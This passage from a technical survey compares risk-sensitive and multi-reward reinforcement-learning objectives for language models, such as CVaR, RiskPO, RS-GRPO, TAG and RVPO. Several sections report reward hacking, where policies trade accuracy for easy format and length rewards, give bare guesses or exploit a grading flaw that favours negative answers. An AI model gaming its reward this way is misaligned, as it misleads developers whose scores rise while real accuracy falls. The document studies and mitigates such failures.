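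In one example from the film task, the prompt calls a film awful and its plot stupid, and breaks off just as it turns to the acting. The risk-averse policy continues by calling the acting fantastic and saying that the reviewer would watch the film over and over. This continuation scores 0.69, compared with −1.50 for the ordinary policy's. The sentiment classifier rewards the sudden switch to praise, but a reader would probably find the review incoherent. The method improved the worst scores as intended, but it cannot detect that the classifier is measuring the wrong thing.

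### One policy for many levels of caution

The right α depends on the use, since medical advice calls for more caution than casual conversation. In risk-conditioned fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues train one policy that takes α as an input, so a user can choose α after training. A small network turns α into weights for five sets of adjustments to the model's attention parameters, which adds about 1% to the model's size.

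They also apply CVaR to each prompt separately, so that easy prompts still contribute alongside difficult ones. A second network predicts the threshold this requires for each prompt and α. With α at 0.2, each response above the predicted threshold raises it by one unit, and each response at or below it lowers it by four. These changes cancel when a fifth of the responses are at or below the threshold.

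Training used α values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the table shows test results at two values between these. Each cell gives the CVaR at the tested level for a policy with 70 million parameters, and higher is better.

| Task and tested level | Trained at 0.1 only | Trained at 0.9 only | Trained at the tested level | Risk-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, 0.2 | 8.48 | 5.57 | 8.58 | 8.54 |
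| Safe answers, 0.8 | 9.14 | 8.74 | 9.21 | 9.19 |
| Film reviews, 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Film reviews, 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The risk-conditioned policy performs nearly as well as policies trained separately for each risk level. On safety, however, adjusting the risk level gains little, because the most cautious fixed policy does almost as well at level 0.8 as the policy trained for that level. On film reviews, too much caution lowers the score from 0.91 to 0.79, but the standard deviations are about 0.25.

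The risk-conditioned policy also did about as well as the specially trained ones when a separate language model judged the answers, so the result doesn't depend entirely on the scores used in training. Liu and colleagues still list reward hacking among their limitations.

### Binary rewards switch the lower tail off

Sentiment and safety scores are graded, whereas a verifier for maths returns 0 or 1. Let p be the pass rate, the share of the policy's answers to a problem that are correct. A share 1 − p of the results are then zeros. If this is at least α, the worst share α contains only zeros and CVaR is 0. Otherwise, the zeros fill 1 − p of the worst share and ones fill the remaining α − (1 − p). Dividing by α gives

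CVaR = 0 if p ≤ 1 − α, and 1 − (1 − p)/α if p > 1 − α

At α = 0.2, CVaR is zero for every pass rate up to 80%, so a policy that improves from 10% to 70% on a problem gets no credit. CVaR is 0.25 at a pass rate of 85%, 0.5 at 90% and 1 at 100%.

The gradient shows the same thing. When the success rate is below 80%, the quantile q is 0, no result lies below it, and every weight in the gradient is zero. Above 80%, q is 1, so wrong answers get a weight of −1 and correct ones get 0. This is the ordinary gradient with a baseline of 1, multiplied by 1/α = 5. With binary rewards, CVaR on a single problem therefore stops training if the problem is hard for the policy and speeds it up otherwise, without changing its direction.

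### Scoring several questions together

*RISKPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by grouping five questions into a bundle and scoring the bundle by its number of correct answers, from 0 to 5. The policy writes several answers to each question, and the method shuffles them into bundles so that each bundle has one answer per question and each answer belongs to exactly one bundle. All answers in a bundle receive the same advantage.

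If all five questions have the same pass rate p, the worst fifth of the bundle scores includes a nonzero score once (1 − p)⁵ falls below 0.2, which happens at a pass rate of 28% instead of 80%. RiskPO gives extra weight, set by ω, to scores below the 20% quantile a, ordinary weight to those between a and the 80% quantile b, and none to those above b. With the middle range included, the signal begins at a pass rate of about 4%.

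The advantage of a bundle with score R is

- a − b − (1 + ω)·(a − R) if R is at most a
- R − b if R is between a and b
- 0 if R is above b

With a = 1, b = 4 and ω = 1, scores from 0 to 5 give advantages of −5, −3, −2, −1, 0 and 0. The first correct answer in a bundle raises the advantage by two, the next three raise it by one each, and the fifth adds nothing. RiskPO keeps running estimates of a and b over all recent bundles, so a bundle ends up in the lower tail mostly because its questions are hard.

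Bundling makes the update nonzero even for groups in which every answer is wrong, and Ren and colleagues present it as a cure for such groups. If the policy fails a question in all eight attempts, each wrong answer joins a different bundle and gets that bundle's advantage. But the shuffle determines which wrong answers are bundled with good answers, so on average the advantages contain no information about how to solve the question. Bundling does give more weight to a rare success on a hard question, when the policy produces one.

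They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and compared the results with those from GRPO and DAPO, a GRPO variant with several engineering changes. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 20.0 | 20.0 | 56.6 | 79.2 | 27.1 | 39.6 | 40.4 |
| DAPO | 30.0 | 26.6 | 58.6 | 78.2 | 29.2 | 40.6 | 43.9 |
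| RiskPO | 33.3 | 33.3 | 60.8 | 81.8 | 29.5 | 41.2 | 46.7 |

RiskPO was best on all six benchmarks. The size of its lead over DAPO is less certain, because three more solved problems on the small AIME sets account for 60% of that lead. On easier maths, code and geometry tasks, RiskPO beat GRPO by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

Performance depended heavily on bundle size. On the two easier maths benchmarks, the average was 68.3% with five questions per bundle, 66.7% with ten and 65.8% with one. GRPO, which optimises mean reward, reached 66.6%, so the risk-averse objective did worse than GRPO with one question per bundle, as the derivation for binary rewards suggests. Training on the mean reward of the same bundles would show how much of the gain comes from optimising the lower tail.

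The training curves add a further detail. GRPO and RiskPO had almost the same mean reward throughout, but RiskPO scored higher on the lower tail and kept a higher entropy, meaning that it spread its probability over more different answers. For a small idealised step, Ren and colleagues show that

change in entropy ≈ −(step size) · Cov( log π(y | x), A(y) )

Entropy therefore falls when the answers to which the policy gives high probability also have high advantages. RiskPO weakens this link by giving no credit for bundles above the 80% quantile. The proof that it always weakens the link assumes a pattern in how confident the model is on easy and hard questions, and Ren's group checked this assumption on one model.

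### Favouring the upper tail

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, do the opposite. Their method, RS-GRPO, maximises

(1/c) · log E[ exp(c·r) ]

for each prompt, where the average runs over the policy's responses. This is the optimistic version of the entropic rule, with c in place of 1/β, applied to different responses instead of different scores for one response. It gives the mean as c approaches zero and the maximum as c grows. The advantage of response i is

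A_i = (1/c) · [ exp(c·r_i) / (group average of exp(c·r)) − 1 ]

Suppose one of eight answers is correct and c is 2. The correct answer gets an advantage of +1.55 and the wrong ones get −0.22, whereas subtracting the group's mean would give +0.88 and −0.13. If seven of eight are correct, the correct answers get +0.06 and the wrong one gets −0.42, instead of +0.13 and −0.88. Compared with subtracting the mean, the update is 1.8 times as large on the hard prompt and about half as large on the easy one. Within each prompt, the advantages stay in the same proportion to one another. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would therefore cancel this effect entirely, and RS-GRPO leaves that division out.

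A stronger reason to favour the upper tail, according to the paper's theory, is that ordinary training can make the best response less likely. For example, suppose three responses have rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0 and probabilities of 1%, 59% and 40%. The second response is above average and very common, so an ordinary step raises its probability a lot, and the probability of the best response falls. With c at 4, the same step raises the probability of the best response. Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in a test with 100 options, where the policy started near a mediocre one. Training on the mean stayed at a reward of 0.6, while training with c of 4 or more reached the best reward of 1, though more slowly when c was very large.

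This argument holds only if some responses earn intermediate rewards. With binary rewards, c changes the size of a prompt's update but not its direction, so any benefit must come from changing the relative weight of prompts.

The maths experiments measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Each table cell gives pass@1 and then pass@32, as percentages averaged over six benchmarks.

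| Model and training data | Before training | GRPO | RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepMath | 6.7 / 30.5 | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepMath | 4.9 / 28.7 | 26.6 / 45.3 | 28.6 / 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17K | 4.9 / 28.7 | 24.5 / 40.0 | 26.4 / 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-12K | 4.9 / 28.7 | 23.7 / 41.8 | 24.8 / 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH-12K | 14.8 / 38.4 | 27.7 / 48.1 | 30.3 / 53.1 |

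RS-GRPO raised pass@32 in every row, by 1.6 to 5.0 points, and pass@1 in all but one. Methods that optimise pass@k directly sometimes did better on pass@32. One of them reached 51.0% with the 7-billion-parameter model on DeepMath, but its pass@1 was 2.4 points lower than RS-GRPO's.

The gain came mostly from problems that GRPO never solved. For 8% of the prompts, GRPO failed in all 1,024 attempts but RS-GRPO sometimes succeeded, and the reverse was true for 3%. But RS-GRPO was slightly less reliable on some problems that GRPO always solved. On Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO lowered pass@32 from 27.9% to 21.0%. RS-GRPO recovered part of this loss, but with many samples it still did worse than the untrained model.

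### Why opposite tails can both beat the mean

RiskPO and RS-GRPO take their tails from different distributions. RiskPO's lower tail consists of bundles with few correct answers, which mostly contain hard questions. RS-GRPO's upper tail consists of the successes on a single prompt, which stand out most when they are rare. Both methods therefore shift weight from successes on easy questions to successes on hard ones.

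The next table shows this for a single question with binary rewards. Each number is the rate at which the objective rises with the pass rate, so a zero means the objective provides no gradient for raising the pass rate.

| Pass rate | Mean | Worst 20% | Best 20% | RS-GRPO, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |

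Training concentrates on hard problems when it emphasises the upper tail of results on a single question or the lower tail of results across many questions. This also explains why a risk-seeking version of RiskPO did badly in an ablation. It led at first, but its accuracy on MATH rose only from 52% to 54%, compared with 56% for the risk-averse version, and its entropy collapsed. The risk-seeking version favoured bundles with high scores, which tend to contain easy questions, so its failure is not evidence against RS-GRPO.

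The methods in both papers are meant to keep the policy exploring, and part of that effect may be unrelated to tails. RiskPO's advantages are never positive, so it only makes sampled answers less likely, which tends to spread probability to other answers. One competing method's advantages were always positive, and its entropy collapsed quickly. Jiang and colleagues attribute its poor results to the always-positive advantages.

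Neither method protects against a verifier that accepts wrong answers, and the emphasis on hard problems can make this worse. The judge from the earlier example accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. It therefore accepts 21% of all answers to a problem that the policy solves 2% of the time, and 83% of all answers to a problem that the policy solves 90% of the time. With c at 2, RS-GRPO gives the first problem 2.7 times as much weight as the second, although nearly all the accepted answers to the first are wrong.

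### Choosing any part of the distribution

Parmas, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Order-Grad*, generalise these objectives. Suppose we draw k responses and sort their rewards from lowest to highest. OrderGrad, their method, lets the developer choose a weight w_j for each rank and maximises

J = Σ w_j · E[ j-th lowest of k rewards ]

Equal weights of 1/k give the mean. Putting all the weight on one rank gives the expected minimum if it is the first rank, the expected maximum if it is the last, and a median if it is the middle one. Weighting only the lowest few ranks approximates CVaR.

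To estimate the gradient from N responses, OrderGrad considers every subset of k responses and computes the weighted sum of its sorted rewards. The advantage of response i is

A_i = k · [ (average over subsets with response i) − (average over subsets without it) ]

The first average estimates what the objective would be if response i were one of the k draws. The second doesn't depend on response i, so it can serve as a baseline, and the resulting gradient estimate is correct on average for any choice of weights. The second average needs at least one subset that leaves out response i, so k must be smaller than N.

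Suppose four responses have rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the objective is to maximise the expected minimum reward of k = 2 responses. Every pair that includes the first response has a minimum of 0.2. The other three pairs have minimums of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, which average 0.53. The first response's advantage is therefore 2 × (0.20 − 0.53) = −0.67. The table gives the advantages of all four responses under three objectives.

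| Reward | Minimum of two | Mean | Maximum of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.67 | −0.47 | −0.27 |
| 0.5 | +0.13 | −0.07 | −0.27 |
| 0.6 | +0.27 | +0.07 | −0.13 |
| 0.9 | +0.27 | +0.47 | +0.67 |

Under the minimum, the two best responses get the same advantage, because neither is the lower response in any pair except the one they form together. Under the maximum, only the best response becomes more likely.

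A small k also reduces the problem with binary rewards. The minimum of two results is 1 only if both are correct, so at a pass rate of p its expected value is p², and its derivative with respect to p is 2p. At a pass rate of 10%, that derivative is 0.2, whereas the derivative of CVaR at 20% is zero. For the maximum of two, the derivative is 2(1 − p), or 1.8. But if only one of the four sampled answers is correct, every pair has a minimum of 0, so all four advantages are zero under the minimum. The weak signal therefore comes only from groups with at least two correct answers.

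In a simple test where Parmas and colleagues could calculate the exact CVaR gradient, a larger k brought the estimate closer to it but made it noisier. Sorting 10,000 rewards takes about a millisecond.

The maths experiments all give more weight to the upper ranks of the reward for solving a problem. The main version averages the best two of four results. Compared with GRPO, it raised pass@256 by 9.2 percentage points on Qwen3-4B-Base and by 2.2 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged over five benchmarks. Compared with a version that counts only the best of four, it raised pass@1 by 5.7 and 1.8 points respectively, so a slightly less extreme tail was better for single answers. Drawing six results instead of four lowered pass@1 and raised pass@256.

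One experiment combined two tails, rewarding correctness in the best two of four responses and penalising length in the longest two. This made the answers much shorter with little loss in pass@k, whereas training with GRPO on correctness minus a length penalty collapsed into very short outputs. None of these experiments tests whether weighting the lower ranks of correctness would help. Parmas and colleagues note that practical use has to account for errors in the reward model, which sorting can't correct.

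### Critics that predict a distribution

PPO's critic predicts the expected return from each point in a response. *DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) instead trains it to predict 200 quantiles of the return, averaged over three output heads. The same prompt and partial answer can lead to many endings, so this distribution again describes the policy's own results, along with any noise in the rewards.

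The policy never uses the tails of this distribution directly. DVPO computes an advantage for every quantile level and then averages them. Each step only adds, subtracts or multiplies by constants, so averaging the quantiles first would give the same number. The predicted spread can affect training only through how the critic learns.

That learning isn't especially pessimistic either. Among other things, the eight terms in the critic's loss narrow the lower tail, widen the upper tail and penalise a predicted mean that is too low. Zhu and colleagues intend the narrow lower tail to suppress noise and the wide upper tail to preserve exploration.

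The DVPO experiments used unreliable rewards. For maths and science, the answer treated as correct was the most frequent of five from the initial model, so the reward was wrong wherever that answer was wrong. For dialogue, the reward came from an imperfect reward model. The experiments also included a worst-case version of PPO, whose critic makes several predictions at each token and uses the lowest. The first two rows of the table give average accuracy on seven maths and science benchmarks, and the last row gives performance in conversations, all in percent.

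| Training task | Before training | GRPO | PPO | Worst-case critic | DVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 34.6 | 35.3 | 34.7 | 36.0 | 39.7 |
| Science | 34.6 | 35.8 | 37.3 | 36.2 | 39.6 |
| Dialogue | 86.3 | 28.8 | 85.2 | no result | 86.8 |

DVPO had the highest average on every task. In dialogue, however, it gained only half a point over the model before reinforcement learning, so its benefit there was avoiding the decline that GRPO suffered. In maths, more than half of its lead over the strongest competitor, Dr. GRPO (36.8%), comes from the small AIME 2024 set.

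DVPO's result also depends on its settings. In the science runs, its average was 36.4% with the risk control set to 0, 39.6% at 0.1 and 37.4% at 0.2. Without the risk control, DVPO did worse than PPO. Using 100 or 500 quantiles instead of 200 lowered the average to 38.4% or 37.6%, respectively. Zhu and colleagues report these comparisons on the same benchmarks as the main result, so choosing the best setting may have inflated DVPO's lead.

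The worst-case critic is more directly relevant to pessimism because it replaces an ordinary estimate with a minimum. It beat PPO by 1.3 points in maths but lost by 1.1 points in science. With a smaller model trained on science, it lost by 0.7 points. In dialogue, it could not keep to the required format. However, the minimum applies to predictions of the return and leaves the reward at the end of the response unchanged. A policy that gives the most frequent answer therefore still receives full reward when that answer is wrong, however low the critic's predictions were during the response.

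## Several criteria combined into one reward

Developers often want an answer to meet several criteria, such as being correct, following a required format and staying within a length limit. *DVAO* (2026) describes the usual practice as taking a weighted average, either of the rewards or of advantages computed separately for each reward.

Suppose a policy can respond to a hard maths problem in two ways, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. Long reasoning exceeds the limit half the time and then fails on correctness, format and length. A quick guess always meets the format and length criteria but is rarely correct.

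| Strategy | Correct | Format | Length | Average of the mean | Average of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning | 40% | 50% | 50% | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Quick guess | 5% | 100% | 100% | 0.68 | 0.05 |

Training on the mean favours guessing even though every score in the table is correct. A cautious summary of several judges' verdicts on each criterion would not help, because there are no scoring errors to guard against.

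Giving correctness a larger weight can help, but the weight needed depends on the problem. Here, correctness must count about 2.9 times as much as each other criterion. If long reasoning succeeded only 10% of the time, correctness would have to count 20 times as much.

### A rising reward with falling accuracy

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) observed this when they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on 10,000 maths problems. The reward was the sum of scores for accuracy, format and length. The length score was 1 up to 2,800 tokens and fell to 0 at 3,000.

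Between steps 35 and 40, the average sum rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 25.8% to 9.0%. Format and length together gained 0.70, which outweighed the 0.17 lost on accuracy. Responses also became much shorter, although the length score gives no credit for going below 2,800 tokens. A short answer was presumably the safest way to finish in the required format.

The sum alone would have looked like progress. Yuan and colleagues detect the problem by recording all three scores for each response and tracking the share of responses that score (0, 1, 1), meaning they are wrong but well formatted and within the limit.

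Their remedy, AMRP, keeps the weighted sum but adjusts the weights during training. A criterion's weight is proportional to the product of three factors:

- log(1 + exp(k·(average over all criteria − its own average))), which is large for criteria that lag behind
- 1 + λ·(standard deviation / average), which is large for unstable criteria
- log(1 + exp(−k·(recent change))), which is large for criteria that are stagnating or getting worse

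In the maths runs, k was 5 and λ was 1. With the averages from step 40 and no recent change, accuracy would get a weight of about 2.87, and format and length would get about 0.06 each. A wrong answer with perfect format and length would then get a reward of 0.13 instead of 2.

The table shows the results in percent. DRBO is an earlier method, and this version gives more weight to whichever criteria score lowest.

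| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | AMC accuracy | AIME 2024 accuracy | Average format score | Average length score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 55.3 | 26.0 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Equal weights | 72.0 | 33.8 | 6.8 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| DRBO, lowest criteria first | 78.0 | 47.3 | 5.3 | 97.0 | 96.9 |
| AMRP | 86.6 | 63.6 | 32.0 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

Equal weights made the model much less accurate than it was before training. AMRP avoided this and improved accuracy on the two harder benchmarks, but its average over the three criteria was 66.8, compared with 75.4 for equal weights. AMRP is better only if accuracy matters more than the other two criteria. Most developers would agree that it does, but equal weights don't reflect this. Emphasising the lowest-scoring criteria, as DRBO does, wasn't enough alone.

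These are single runs, and the AIME set has only 30 problems. Yuan's group repeated each problem 32 times but decoded greedily, so the repeats add little information. They also didn't train a model on accuracy alone, so we can't tell whether the format and length rewards were worth including.

The damage also depended on the algorithm and the model. With equal weights, average accuracy was 37.5% under GRPO but 54.3% under PPO, where AMRP reached 57.8%. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rose even with equal weights, from 8.5% to 15.9%, and reached 18.6% with AMRP.

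The same problem can occur with criteria that seem closely related. In a task that rewarded correct answers and good citations, one response cited a document containing the right name, Rob Davies, but the response itself described a government department and didn't name him. For helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which mostly rose together, AMRP scored only about half a point higher than equal weights.

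### Why the easier criterion wins

Li and colleagues define multi-reward hacking as a property of the combined reward. It occurs if every policy that maximises the combined reward has a lower true reward than some policy that does not maximise it.

They explain the drift with a simplified model of one prompt, where the policy can answer in two useful ways. A quick answer is always short and is correct with probability η. A careful answer is both correct and short with probability η. Otherwise it is correct but long with probability ρ, and fails on both criteria with probability 1 − ρ. If the aggregation rule f treats the two criteria alike, the quick answer's lead in expected reward is

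(1 − η) · (1 − ρ) · [ f(one criterion met) − f(neither met) ]

With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the careful answer is correct 91% of the time and the quick one 10% of the time. The quick answer still has the higher mean reward, 0.55 versus 0.505, because it always earns the brevity reward.

Li's group prove that an idealised version of GRPO then moves all probability to the quick answer, regardless of the starting policy. The proof covers every rule that treats the criteria alike, never lowers the reward when another criterion is met, and gives a higher reward for meeting one criterion than for meeting none.

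Some cautious rules also satisfy these conditions. With β = 0.5, the soft minimum, which is the entropic rule applied to criteria, gives 0.28 for meeting one of two criteria, and the quick answer scores 0.355 to the careful answer's 0.329. The proof does not cover the strict minimum, because that rule gives no reward for meeting only one criterion. But both strategies average 0.1 under the strict minimum, so it does not favor the careful one either.

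### Rewarding brevity only in correct answers

Trust-anchored gating (TAG), the remedy from Li's group, treats one criterion as the anchor and counts the others only when the answer meets it. With correctness as the anchor, the reward is

correctness · (1 + λ · brevity) / (1 + λ)

When λ is 1, a wrong answer gets 0, a correct long answer gets 0.5, and a correct short answer gets 1. In the example, the careful answer now scores higher, 0.505 to 0.1.

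To choose the anchor, the method trains a separate policy on each reward for 300 steps and measures each policy's KL divergence per token from the original model. The reward that produces the smallest divergence becomes the anchor, since a large divergence suggests that the policy has found an unusual trick for raising its reward. In the tests on Qwen models, the other reward produced 2.8 to 23 times as much divergence as correctness did. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small divergence doesn't guarantee agreement with the true reward. A developer who already knows that correctness matters most can make it the anchor without these training runs.

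They tested the method on maths with two additional rewards. One rewarded answers under 200 tokens. The other was a deliberate grading flaw that rewarded any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer. The table gives pass@4 in percent, with average length in tokens in brackets.

| Reward | 1.7B model, brevity | 1.7B model, negative answer | 4B model, brevity | 4B model, negative answer |
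|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.0 (479) | 14.0 | 7.6 (497) | 7.6 |
| Correctness only | 48.1 (328) | 48.1 | 63.4 (310) | 63.4 |
| Mean | 13.8 (9) | 2.6 | 22.0 (9) | 4.1 |
| 90% correctness, 10% other | 20.2 (40) | 4.0 | 21.3 (9) | 61.6 |
| Minimum | 14.2 (9) | 38.7 | 21.9 (9) | 5.1 |
| TAG | 45.3 (220) | 49.4 | 58.1 (175) | 63.2 |

When trained on the mean reward, the policies learned to give bare guesses of about nine tokens or to answer negatively almost every time. Giving the second reward a small weight prevented this in only one of four cases, again because GRPO's normalisation cancels the small weight whenever all answers to a prompt are wrong and only some are short.

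Training on the minimum also failed, even though the minimum never rewards a wrong answer for being short. Before training, only 0.6% of the smaller model's answers were both correct and short. Guessing raised that share to 12.5%, because a bare guess is short and sometimes right by chance. The policy could therefore increase the minimum about twentyfold without learning to solve anything. TAG reached 16.4%, so a better solution existed, but training on the minimum didn't find it.

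TAG scored 3 to 5 points lower on pass@4 than training on correctness alone, and it shortened the answers by 33% and 44%. In programming tests with a reward for speed, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's pass@4 was 9.6% with the mean reward, 32.5% with correctness alone and 35.5% with TAG.

Randomly leaving out criteria worked less well. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) drops a random share of the criteria at each step, but uses the same remaining criteria for all answers to a prompt. This makes the advantage noisier for answers that depend on a single criterion, but leaves its expected value unchanged apart from scale. Li's group adapted the idea by ignoring the brevity reward half the time. Their two models reached only 54% and 40% of the accuracy they got from training on correctness alone. The original method always keeps at least three criteria, so a test with two is a somewhat unfair comparison.

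### A soft minimum over as many as 17 criteria

TAG needs one criterion that clearly comes first. A rubric for medical answers may have a dozen, none of which is obviously the main one. RVPO, the method of Montero and colleagues, treats them alike and uses a soft minimum. It first normalises each criterion within the group, which takes it outside Li's proof, and then gives each response the advantage

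A = −(1/k) · log( mean of exp(−k·Z_j) )

where Z_j is the response's normalised score on criterion j. Here k takes the place of 1/β in the entropic rule, so a larger k brings the result closer to the minimum.

When the scores are close together, only the first two terms of the rule's series matter, and they again give the mean minus a variance penalty:

A ≈ μ − (k/2) · σ²

where μ is the mean of the response's normalised scores and σ² is their variance across criteria. For example, a response with scores of −1, 0.8 and 0.8 has the same mean as one with 0.2 on all three criteria. With k at 2, the uneven response gets −0.48 (the approximation gives −0.52), while the even one keeps 0.2.

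Montero's group trained Qwen2.5 models on 20,000 medical prompts, each with 5 to 17 criteria that a language model judged as met or not met. They raised k from 0.5 to 2 over 300 steps. The table gives scores, averaged over five training seeds, on HealthBench, a separate set of 5,000 health questions. Each cell shows the best checkpoint's score, then the final checkpoint's.

| Reward | 3B model | 7B model | 14B model |
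|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score from the judge | 0.167 → 0.072 | 0.196 → 0.160 | 0.242 → 0.143 |
| Weighted sum of the criteria | 0.179 → 0.064 | 0.213 → 0.035 | 0.232 → 0.039 |
| Mean of normalised criteria (GDPO) | 0.178 → 0.111 | 0.192 → 0.022 | 0.207 → 0.042 |
| Mean minus variance | 0.172 → 0.023 | 0.215 → 0.160 | 0.222 → 0.153 |
| Minimum | 0.180 → 0.136 | 0.190 → 0.041 | 0.243 → 0.157 |
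| Soft minimum (RVPO) | 0.180 → 0.154 | 0.214 → 0.152 | 0.254 → 0.217 |

RVPO beat the mean of normalised criteria at every model size, but for the smallest model its lead at the best checkpoint was only 0.002. Most of its advantage came later, when the scores under the mean collapsed, so a developer who can stop at the best checkpoint gains much less from RVPO. At 7 billion parameters, asking the judge for one overall score, which needs no aggregation rule, gave a slightly higher final score than RVPO.

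The final score is also sensitive to the choice of k. In single runs with the 7-billion-parameter model, raising k from 0.5 to 2 gave a final score of 0.204, but starting at 1 instead gave 0.000. Montero's group chose the first schedule by its final score, without a separate development set. Over five seeds it averaged only 0.152, a drop one would expect after picking the best of several noisy results.

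The benefit was also limited to the medical task. On 198 difficult science questions, RVPO and the mean reward gave broadly similar accuracy in single runs. In tool use, with one reward for correct calls and one for format, RVPO learned the format faster but finished about as accurate as training on the mean reward.

### Noisy criteria and criteria that no answer meets

*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) points out that averaging over criteria partly cancels independent judging errors, as averaging over scorers does. When the reward is the minimum over criteria, a single mistaken rejection can determine it.

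Montero's group tested this with the 3-billion-parameter model by randomly flipping half of the verdicts on one criterion, which makes them uninformative. The criterion's weight rose from 0.92 to 2.10 times an equal share under the minimum, and from 1.01 to 1.19 times under RVPO. With ten criteria, the minimum would thus give the noisy criterion about 21% of the weight, which is harmful but far from enough to control the whole update. HealthBench scores changed by at most 0.008. The flips were random, so the policy had no consistent error to exploit. The noisy criterion would probably have mattered more if there had been only two or three criteria.

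The weight of 0.92 is surprising, because Montero and colleagues chose a criterion that was reliably the weakest. Normalisation may explain this. If 15 of 16 responses meet an easy criterion, the one that fails gets a normalised score of −3.87. If only one meets a hard criterion, it gets +3.87 and the other 15 get −0.26 each. With k = 2 and two other criteria that both score 0, the soft minimum gives an advantage of −3.32 for failing the easy criterion but only +0.20 for meeting the hard one. The mean would give −1.29 and +1.29. A soft minimum of normalised scores therefore mainly penalises rare failures on easy criteria and gives little credit for rare successes on hard ones.

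AMRP would probably handle a noisy criterion badly too. If a judge passes a random 5% of answers, that criterion has a low average, a high relative spread and no progress, so all three factors raise its weight.

Criteria that no response meets are common. *RuACT* (2026) examined 122,768 pairs of prompts and criteria while training a 4-billion-parameter model on the same medical dataset. In 25% of the pairs, all eight responses failed the criterion, and in 36% all eight met it. Under a weighted sum, both kinds of criteria add the same amount to every response's reward and cancel out. Under a minimum of the raw verdicts, one criterion that every response fails sets all eight rewards to zero. At least 75% of the groups contained such a criterion, so the minimum would have removed the training signal from those prompts.

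Normalising first prevents this total loss, because a criterion that gives every response the same verdict becomes 0 for all of them. But if that 0 is included when taking the minimum, no response can score above 0, however well it does on the other criteria.

The model can meet many of these criteria. When *RuACT* stated a failed criterion in the prompt, the share of responses that met it rose from 1% to 91%. The method therefore shows such criteria to a copy of the model and trains the policy, which doesn't see them, to imitate the copy's predictions. Together with finer criteria where all responses had passed, this raised the average on four benchmarks from 56.5% to 59.1%. No aggregation rule could have taught the policy to meet the failed criteria, since the original responses contained no success to reward.

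*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) offers a compromise between the sum and the minimum. It sorts the criteria into groups, gives credit for a group only if the response meets all its criteria, and adds up the credit. Suppose a group has three independent criteria that the policy meets 90%, 90% and 10% of the time. Raising one of the easy rates by one percentage point increases the chance of credit for the group by only 0.09 points, while raising the hard one by the same amount increases it by 0.81 points. The policy therefore has little to gain from pursuing easy criteria, and a criterion it can never meet blocks credit only for its own group.
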